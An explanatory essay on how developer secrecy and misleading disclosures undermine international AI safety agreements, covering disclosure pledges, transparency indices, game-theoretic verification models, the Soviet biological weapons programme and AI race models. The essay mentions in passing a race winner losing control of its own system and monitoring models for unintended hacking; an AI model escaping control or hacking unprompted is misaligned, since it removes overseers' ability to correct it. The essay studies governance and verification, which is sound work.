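# How secrecy and misleading disclosures by AI developers weaken international safety agreements and oversight

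## What AI developers disclose, and what safety agreements exist

In international agreements on AI safety, states or companies accept limits on advanced AI, promise safeguards for it, or agree to share information about it. The agreements concern models trained by a small number of organisations, most of them companies in the United States and China. These developers (or "labs") know far more about their models than anyone else, including how much computing power the training took, which dangerous tasks a model can do, and what went wrong during testing. Governments mostly learn such things from the developer, if at all.

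OpenAI finished training its GPT-4 model in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. During those seven months, its staff, its partner Microsoft and a group of invited testers worked with a model much more capable than any on sale, while the public had no confirmation that it existed. This was legal and, at the time, unremarkable, but it raises the question of how well states can keep an agreement on such models, or regulators can supervise them, when the developer decides what everyone else knows.

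### Four kinds of secrecy

The most complete kind of secrecy is a hidden project, in which a state or company trains advanced AI without outsiders knowing that the effort exists or how large it is. This is usually called covert development when the outsiders had a right to know, for example under a treaty. The developer's own government is probably the outsider most likely to know, since large training efforts need a lot of chips and electricity, and the government may be paying for them. The developer wants to hide the project from rival states and whoever inspects on their behalf.

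GPT-4 in late 2022 was a milder case, in which a known company had an undisclosed model. The public and competitors do not know about such a model, though the home government may. The developer can still use it for its own programming and research, which is called internal deployment, so the model can have a considerable effect before any customer uses it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for US officials to examine frontier models before public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The scheme would presumably miss a model that the developer never intends to release.

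(An unreleased model need not be an undisclosed one. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for unrestricted release in 2026, yet outsiders could read how it had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, at costs as low as under $50 a run, an episode that opens the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).)

More often, the public knows a model exists but lacks particular facts about it. Developers disclose most of their information in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A system card is a report published alongside a model that covers its capabilities, testing and risks. A developer can publish both and still leave out the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), a failed test or an incident. How much an omission matters depends on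 who else knows the missing fact. A training method that a developer explains to its regulator but keeps from competitors is an ordinary trade secret, and oversight can still work. If the regulator doesn't know the missing fact either, it has to rely on the developer's claims.

A disclosure is misleading if it is false or if it leaves a false impression through what it omits or when it appears. The line between withholding and misleading isn't sharp, because a system card that covers only the tests a model passed can leave a false impression without containing a false sentence. A false claim in an advertisement misleads customers, while the same claim in a regulatory filing can determine whether a regulator acts. In one respect, a false claim is also worse than silence, because an official who gets no answer at least knows to keep asking.

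Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain why states withhold information from each other even on safety. A state in the lead fears that joint research will help the other side catch up. Some safety work, such as testing whether a model has chemical, biological or nuclear weapons capabilities, also involves military secrets. These are decent reasons, but each side of an agreement between rivals wants proof from the other, and a confidential filing with the other side's regulator provides none unless it trusts that regulator.

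### The agreements in force

Developers or governments have committed to disclose information about advanced AI under six current arrangements. None of the six provides verification between states, which would mean using collected information to judge whether a party keeps its commitments. Only the European arrangement is backed by law.

| Arrangement | What members reveal, and to whom | Binding? | Outside check? |
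|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | Companies publish safety frameworks; more sensitive detail goes to "trusted actors" such as home governments | No | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes share testing methods with one another | No | None |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | Companies answer a questionnaire for publication | No | None |
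| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies send frameworks, model reports and serious-incident reports to the EU's AI Office | The code is voluntary; the AI Act behind it is law | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Governments share testing practices and alerts about serious incidents | No published binding text | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Internal teams and outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board | No | An auditor of the company's choice, due by 31 December 2026 |

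The Seoul commitments are the oldest company pledge in the table. Sixteen companies signed at first, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In those cases they promised to share the details with trusted actors "as appropriate". In effect, each company decides when the exception applies.

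In July 2026, two years after the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, found that five leading developers had published and updated fuller frameworks. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had none. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Such a condition is hard to reconcile with what these companies signed in Seoul, but the commitments contain no procedure for objecting.

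Governments made their own declarations at the same summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement of shared intentions. Bucknall and colleagues class this as mere coordination, in which the parties acknowledge common goals and then pursue them separately. They reserve the word "collaboration" for joint work, such as a joint testing exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes. The international network of such institutes, which began in November 2024 and was renamed in December 2025, does this sort of testing. Its members are government bodies from the US, the UK, the EU and elsewhere, but not China. Better testing methods are useful to everyone, but developers have no obligations to the network.

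The G7 framework goes a little further because it has companies answer a common set of questions about risk management. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the framework and published a comparison of the first answers in September 2025. Common questions make companies easier to compare, but the answers can still be false, and a company can decline to take part without penalty.

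The EU code is different because it is backed by law. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it meets duties the AI Act already imposes. For the most capable models, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and they report serious incidents. The public gets a summary only where one would help to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties, including by fines, took effect in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses them. This arrangement lets the regulator see trade secrets without exposing them to competitors, but some companies and models fall outside the code or the law.

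The US–China dialogue involves governments only. Bucknall and colleagues record two precedents from 2024: a meeting of officials on AI in Geneva in May, and an agreement between the two presidents in November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The present talks started inside the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced a "first dialogue on AI" under that heading on 24 September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and within two days the White House was promising a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" for the whole technology.)

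The US and Chinese delegations have made modest progress so far. In September they agreed to set up a dedicated channel for major AI incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described further aims before a November trip to China, including exchanging best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The incident channel may prove the most useful item, but governments can share only what they know, and they will have little to share if their developers report incidents late or not at all. The United Daily News report gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unconfirmed whether the two sides met that day.

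According to Bessent, that November trip produced a separate understanding between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Compliance would be very hard to check because the promise is unwritten and concerns the inside of two military command systems.

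Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. It runs to a single page, Crowell & Moring note, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and sees that problems get fixed.
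- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both.

The reports go no further than the board, and on this description no layer includes a report to a regulator, the public or another signatory. The accord therefore creates much new information about safety but lets the developer decide who sees it. The companies have no common auditor or test method, although they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

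The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance. During the accord's first three months, a company could therefore be in good standing without an auditor.

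### How much developers publish

Because developers are required to disclose so little, most of what outsiders know about a model is what its developer chose to publish. Several groups try to measure how much developers disclose, but their methods differ enough that the scores need careful interpretation.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. Its staff gathered public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades. On information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, Meta got a D+, and the other five got a D or D-. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and this was xAI's first refusal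 since the first edition.

The information-sharing grade is an imperfect measure of secrecy. Its ten indicators include whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, its engagement with safety regulation, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its worries. Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because customers can then add their own safety controls and anyone can scrutinise the result. The complaint is partly fair, since outsiders can test a model whose weights they have, but they can't learn from the weights how the company decided that release was safe.

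More fundamentally, the institute says it cannot verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a flagship model. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas. The lack of disclosure about compute is a problem because many proposed limits on AI would be based on it. The team changed the indicators and the list of companies between the two editions, so companies disclosing less can explain only part of the drop.

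For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or programming on a user's behalf, the best count is the AI Agent Index, which the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises. The researchers took 30 prominent agents and tried to fill in 45 fields on each, using public information and correspondence with developers, as of the end of 2025. They came up empty on only 198 of 1,350 fields, about 15%. Much of what was missing concerned safety, though:

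- Four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- For 25 of the 30, developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 they gave no data from third-party testing.
- Among browser agents, which act with the most autonomy, 64% of the safety fields were blank, against 43% for chat agents.

Leon Staufer, who led the update, objects that many developers document the underlying language model but not the agent built on it. The model's system card seems a weak guide to an agent's main risks, because the agent's tools, memory and permissions determine what it can do to the outside world, and testing the model alone does not test them.

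Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what happens after models are released. The organisation reviewed more than 150 documents to rate 13 model providers on four practices. It rated the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations "moderate" and everyone else's "limited", and concluded that the public does not know how common serious incidents are. It also noted that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead developers to share information privately. If so, public transparency scores and oversight can move in opposite directions. A developer that started sending its incident reports to a regulator instead of publishing them would lose points on a public index, even though the regulator would know as much as before, or more.

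All four measures cover only known companies, and mostly products that anyone can use, so they would miss a hidden project. They detect withheld facts fairly well but hardly any false statements. The only direct check on undisclosed models is a set of three questions about internal deployment in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which four of the nine companies did not answer. OpenAI did respond, but the institute still urged it to assess the risks of internal deployment before a model goes into broad use inside the company, rather than afterwards.

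## Why hidden development breaks agreements to hold back

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size for two years. From the first day, their chips do less valuable work, their companies lose sales, and their armed forces wait longer for tools they want. Each state accepts these losses because the other bears them too, and because both would rather avoid a race.

Suppose one of the states could keep training in secret. It would benefit from the other's restraint and finish the two years with a better model. The other state knows this. If it can't tell whether its partner is cheating, it has to trust the partner's promise less, while still giving up just as much by holding back. If its doubt is great enough, it does better to leave the agreement or never sign. The partner can foresee this and may leave first, so the agreement can collapse even if nobody has cheated.

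How much doubt an agreement can survive depends on the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone defector gets 2 and the state it deceived gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the other is doing so is above one in nine, so fairly poor verification would be enough. But if secret development were worth 9 to the lone defector, still less than the 10 from mutual restraint, that chance would have to be above one in two.

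In a trust dilemma, nobody wants to cheat a partner they know to be honest. Sceptics of AI agreements mostly worry that some states would want to cheat even then, and a model from arms control research covers that case.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to limit arms when both sides would save money by it. Their model has two players, A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. In each period they bargain over how to divide a fixed amount of value, such as disputed territory or influence. (In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm, which is closer to the situation of the US and China.) Each period goes as follows:

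1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action that ends the game. The costly action could be an attack, sanctions, or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepted, it decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, since B gains bargaining power by showing its new strength.
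4. If B invested and failed, A may or may not receive a signal of the attempt at the start of the next period. If B didn't invest, A never receives such a signal.

A can miss cheating but never detects cheating that didn't happen. Without a deal, B arms whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. Under a deal, A makes more generous offers and B refrains from arming. If A catches B cheating, both return to how they would have behaved without a deal.

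Coe and Vaynman then ask when a closed deal can hold, meaning one in which A relies on its own spies and satellites and B admits nobody. They prove that it can if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

The right side is B's temptation to cheat:

- **W−V** is what B gains from success over being punished. W is B's value once it has the new arms, and V is its value after A has caught and punished it.
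- **λ** is the chance that one period of hidden work succeeds.
- **δ** is the weight that both players put on the next period relative to this one, and is below 1.
- **k** is what a period of cheating costs B.

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. S is the value the deal saves, mainly by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict. It is also the largest reward A can offer B without ending up worse off than with no deal. B loses the reward if its project succeeds, because everyone then sees the result, or if the project fails and A detects it. If τ is the chance of detection, B loses the reward with probability λ + τ(1−λ).

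For an invented example, set δ at 0.9, λ at 0.2, S at 1 and k at 0.05. If the gain W−V is 3, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.05, or 0.49. The left side comes to 0.18 + 0.72τ, so the deal holds only if τ is at least 0.43. If the gain is 5, the temptation rises to 0.85 and τ has to be at least 0.93. The other terms matter to very different degrees:

| Change to the first case | Detection chance needed per period |
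|---|---|
| None (gain of 3) | 0.43 |
| Gain rises to 5 | 0.93 |
| Chance of success (λ) rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Cost of cheating (k) doubles to 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Value saved by the deal (S) doubles to 2 | 0.09 |

Making cheating more expensive barely reduces the detection rate A needs here, while making hidden work a little faster nearly doubles it. The table holds every other payoff fixed, but in the full model S and V also shift when the gain does, so the figures are only a rough guide. The modest detection rate of 0.43 is enough to deter B, but if B cheated anyway and kept going, it would succeed before A caught it about 37% of the time.

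The deals that states have made fit this fairly well. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and reporters watched. The same powers reached no agreement on aircraft, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. The US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in the SALT I talks, after satellites had improved. Coe and Vaynman also point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons matter much less when a hundred are allowed. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that leaves everyone with fairly capable models should be easier to keep than one that forbids them.

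AI resembles the battleships in some ways and the aircraft in others. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide because its data centres would be so large, though they concede this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are computing, so a state that already has many lawful data centres could break an agreement without building any more.

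A single figure for τ can be misleading because a cheater can choose its method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the point that a verification regime is roughly as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is. Suppose a coalition would catch 95% of secret data centres but only 30% of forbidden training runs in declared ones. A sensible cheater would use the declared ones, so τ would be about 0.30, which is too low even for the first case in the table.

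Assuming no false alarms is also a bit optimistic for AI, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one may look the same from outside. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, but a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain, because a state that risks punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

### How much a cheater could gain from AI

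The required detection rate depends heavily on the gain from cheating, and nobody knows how large that gain would be for advanced AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes it could look very large, so it plans for states that spend billions of dollars on a project and perhaps billions more on defeating the monitoring.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simpler model made for AI. Two powers keep an agreement that is worth 1 to each. If one of them cheats and the other finds out, both race. The winner gets U, the loser gets nothing, and with probability D the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Let p be the first cheater's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe. Then cheating doesn't pay as long as:

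U × (1 − D) × p < 1

The longer a cheater keeps its project hidden, the larger its head start and the higher p rises. If the other side detects the cheating quickly, the cheater has almost no head start and p stays near 0.5.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U is at most 1.5 and D at least 0.1. They base the estimate of D on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they assume that the danger would be greater without coordination. With these values, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 0.74, and monitoring could plausibly keep a cheater's odds below that. But if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit drops to about 0.56, which leaves hardly any room for a head start. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe would raise the limit back to about 0.75.

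The same calculation applies to the decision to join. A state that is already ahead has a high chance of winning, p, before it cheats. If that chance is 80% and it values victory at 1.5, it should join only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other side offers it concessions. The model probably makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are, because losing the race is scored as no better than catastrophe. Most governments would presumably rather lose to a rival than be wiped out, and as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, allowing for this can make racing more attractive.

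I think optimists and pessimists about AI agreements disagree mainly over whether a state could expect to win a race safely. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would face a serious risk of war or of losing control of its own system. If governments share this view, they will see little to gain from cheating, and mediocre monitoring is enough. A government that is confident in its engineers will see much more to gain, and an agreement's stability depends on what governments believe, whether or not they are right.

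Discovering a cheat also does damage beyond the violation itself. Aarne and Petrie note that when a state finds one secret data centre, it has to wonder how many others it has missed. If an agreement relies on monitoring alone, its members still have all their chips and could use them for forbidden work as soon as it collapsed. If both sides still want the agreement, the cheater could try to repair trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while.

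### When a government can't see into its own companies

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single player that knows whether it is cheating. This is reasonable for missiles, which governments order and own. With AI, the government would sign the agreement, but companies do most of the training. A government can therefore sincerely promise restraint while one of its companies breaks that promise without the government's knowledge.

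If a company hides a forbidden model from its own government, a rival state might consider that nearly as bad as deliberate cheating by the government, because the model exists either way. The risk also grows with the number of companies. If a country has five leading developers and each is independently 95% likely to comply, the chance that all five comply is only about 77%. A rival that completely trusts the government might therefore still put the country's chance of compliance at about 77%.

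Older treaties deal with this by making states police their own citizens and firms. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Biological Weapons Convention requires members to carry out its ban through national law, and how the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to set up a national authority. An AI agreement could copy either arrangement, but a national authority can vouch only for what it can see. Under the White House accord, reports go no further than each company's board, so the accord alone gives the US government nothing to show the Chinese government. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it has legal powers.

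A company is less able to hide things than a state, because it can't order an intelligence service to protect its secrets and would struggle to build a large data centre without its government noticing. It can more easily conceal how it uses chips it is known to have, what its tests found, or what an unreleased model is doing inside the company.

Hidden work by companies also makes accusations harder to settle. If a rival's spies find a forbidden training run and the government honestly denies knowing about it, the denial will sound the same as a lie. An agreement that excused governments for violations they didn't know about would give them a reason not to look. Holding a state responsible for its companies regardless of what it knew avoids that problem, but it means honest governments will sometimes face consequences for violations their companies hid from them. Governments might accept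 this only if they first get the power to inspect those companies.

### Does reluctance spread from outsiders to members?

Companies can also weaken an agreement by staying outside it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, describes how this might happen in a defense of its own proposed treaty. Companies outside the coalition don't bear its compliance costs, so they can undercut companies inside, which then lobby their governments against joining. The outside companies also lobby against joining, since they would keep the profits from getting close to superintelligence without bearing the losses from a disaster. More responsible companies in states considering joining then grow wary of competing with them, and the team suggests that this reluctance could spread.

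A small difference in how much competition one company can bear can decide whether a coalition loses one member or all of them. Suppose five companies are in a coalition and one is outside. The first member will stay only if there are no outsiders, the second will tolerate one, the third two, the fourth three, and the fifth four. The single outsider drives out the first member, which makes two outsiders, so the second member leaves too, and so on until all five have left. But if the second member can tolerate two outsiders, only the first leaves.

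Some AI companies that weakened their pledges to pause now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is some evidence that companies do think this way. Those pledges were voluntary, though, and a company that has to obey the law can't leave so easily. It would have to move abroad or persuade its government to withdraw from the agreement.

The history of nuclear weapons is more encouraging. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, most of the world responded with sanctions rather than leaving too. But North Korea's bomb didn't take customers from companies in other countries, so the commercial pressure in the MIRI team's argument was absent. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI coalition could withstand that pressure.

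The team proposes making it unprofitable to stay outside the agreement by banning imports of AI services from non-member countries and cutting those countries off from advanced chips. The chip cut-off looks strong if both the US and China are members. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies dominate the specialised memory. An outsider without good chips isn't much of a competitor. The import bans are weaker because they protect members' companies at home but not in other countries where both they and outsiders might want to sell.

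Neither measure does much about a hidden project inside the coalition, which already has chips and may have nothing to sell yet. The team itself worries that members could secretly move research to countries outside the agreement. This seems to me the more serious version of the problem, because a company can adjust to a competitor it can see, but it can't easily tell whether the other members are keeping their word. Companies may respond to that uncertainty by assuming the worst. (They may not, and in some models of AI races, developers who don't know how far their rivals have got take fewer risks.)

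### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best-known case of a hidden programme under a treaty is the Soviet Union's production of biological weapons. The US gave up its own offensive programme first, when President Nixon ended offensive research in November 1969 and ordered existing stockpiles destroyed (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The US programme was substantial, and one plant in Arkansas could produce 650 tons of agent a month, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999).

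Britain then drafted a treaty that included on-site verification and a ban on research. The US and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The Soviet Union violated the convention from the day it entered into force, 26 March 1975.

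Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that the Politburo set up in 1973 and 1974 to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Davis gives a sense of the scale:

- Biopreparat had 52 sites and employed at least 50,000 people at its height. The Ministry of Defence probably had another 15,000 at its own facilities.
- Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site.
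- At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent, mostly plague, anthrax, smallpox and a few others.
- Long-range missiles with plague warheads were available for launch before 1985.

Western governments had some warning. Anthrax leaked from a facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but a senior British official still described the threat as nebulous that year. The programme's size became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a second senior defector, Kanadjan Alibekov, followed in 1992. Western experts had still not gained access to some of the Ministry of Defence sites when Davis wrote in 1999.

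In Coe and Vaynman's model, τ was very low, the Soviet leadership saw a large gain, and it cheated. But Davis writes that Soviet leaders, for their part, didn't believe the US would be so foolish as to abandon its weapons. American intelligence may have made this worse by spreading false stories of a continuing secret US programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which reports the findings of the biological weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They think the Soviet Union increased its production of anthrax weapons at least partly for this reason. The model rules out false signals of this kind. The deception can't be the whole explanation, since FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says only that it may have reinforced a belief Soviet leaders already held.

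The aftermath fits the theory less well. The US didn't go back to making biological weapons when it learned the truth, and the convention survived, with 187 parties when Wasil and colleagues reviewed it in 2024. An enormous hidden violation defeated the agreement's purpose without causing the other members to leave. I think the most likely reason is that US restraint never really depended on the Soviet promise. The US had already decided it could do without these weapons, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

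No leading AI power has given up advanced AI in this way, so a similar discovery would probably do much more damage to an AI agreement. Stored biological weapons also earned nothing, whereas a company can use a hidden AI model every day to write software and speed up its research. That makes cheating more valuable, and its early gains can make later work faster.

Other differences make AI harder to hide. Biopreparat could pass for a pharmaceutical industry, but I doubt that a new data centre drawing as much power as a city could be disguised. The Soviet Union could also keep tens of thousands of people quiet in a closed society, while many AI researchers work for private companies and change jobs often. But the Soviet secret held for well over a decade, and a hidden AI project might need only a year or two, so a defector's warning as late as Pasechnik's would come after the race was over.

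## When secrecy makes an AI race safer or more dangerous

Secret AI work weakens a safety agreement because members can't tell whether the others are limiting their work as agreed. Most AI developers, though, are competing without such an agreement, and a developer that learns exactly how close its rivals are may cut corners on safety. If so, secrecy could make a disaster less likely.

### The case for ignorance

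*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

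A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting, since a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions.

Suppose two teams compete and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e), or s·e, more than losing, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. It also accepts an extra disaster risk of ε in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2e), where neither team benefits from changing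 its choice. If μ is 2e or more, both take full precautions.

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. Stronger teams can take more precautions and still compete, so assume a team with capability x chooses safety s = a·x. Its score is then (1 − a)x, and lowering its safety by ε lets it beat rivals with up to ε/(1 − a) more capability. The expected gain is a·x·e·ε/((1 − a)μ), and the expected loss is ε·x/μ, which is ε times its existing chance of winning. These are equal when a = 1/(1 + e). The stronger team always wins, and its safety is proportional to its capability, so the danger comes mostly from races in which both teams are weak.

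If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level s depends on its margin Δ. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if its margin exceeds e. The leader therefore takes more precautions when its margin is large, and almost none when the teams are nearly tied.

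With two teams, the stronger one's capability averages 2μ/3 and its margin over the weaker one averages μ/3. These averages give the risks of disaster shown below for small μ. For larger μ, the formulas change because some teams reach full safety.

| What the two teams know | Risk for small μ | Risk for larger μ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(2e), if μ < 2e | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), if μ < 1 + e | (1 + e)²/(3μ²) |
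| Both capabilities | 1 − μ/(3e), if μ < e | e/μ − e²/(3μ²) |

Some worked cases show how much the answer moves around. The last row uses the general formulas for five teams.

| Race | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
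| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. In the first row, the risk is 1/3 with private knowledge and 5/12 with public knowledge, and the relative difference grows much larger as skill matters more. This is because serious risk under private knowledge requires two weak teams, and the chance of that falls with the square of μ. Under public knowledge, two teams only need to be close in skill, and the chance of that falls more slowly.

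In the third row, publicity is safer than private knowledge. A team that can tolerate its rival's success will concede a race it can see it is losing, and the leader then has less need to take risks. If the team can't see how far behind it is, it keeps competing. At an enmity of 0.5, publicity remains safer until μ reaches about 1.67. The last row makes the case for secrecy hard to apply to today's industry, because with five fierce competitors it makes almost no difference whether they know each other's capabilities.

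### Adding luck to the race

The 2013 model assumes that the highest score wins for certain. Two tied teams will therefore undercut each other all the way to zero safety, since the tiniest advantage wins the whole prize. Research is rarely that predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. If k is a team's score, c − s, the chance that team i beats team j is:

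exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The decisiveness of the race, m, sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the race approaches the 2013 model. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

Luck makes the biggest difference to teams that know they are tied, because a team has little reason to risk a disaster for an advantage that luck will probably cancel. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by only mε/4. Balancing this gain against the cost as before gives a safety level of 2/(m·e). With e = 1, tied teams take full precautions up to m = 2, but their safety falls to 0.33 at m = 6 and 0.1 at m = 20.

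Public information is therefore less dangerous than private information in most of these races, and more dangerous only in highly decisive ones. In their illustration, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous at m = 6. A typical lead between two such teams is about 0.48, and at m = 6 a team with that lead wins about 95% of the time if both teams are equally safe. So secrecy about rivals starts to help only when a typical lead nearly settles the race. It doesn't help much at the far extreme of this example, where the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 0.49 with either public or private information. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every m.

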